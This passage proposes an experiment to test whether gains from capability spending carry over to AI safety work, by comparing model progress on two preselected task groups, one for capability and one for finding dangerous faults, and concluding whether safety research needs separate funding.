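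Researchers could test OpenAI's prediction in the same way as the one about office work. They would choose two groups of tasks in advance, one on making AI more capable and one on finding its dangerous faults, with answers equally hard to check. If a company increased its spending only on the first group and its models improved equally fast at both, the gains on the second would come mostly from transfer. If the models improved more slowly at the second, safety research would need its own funding.
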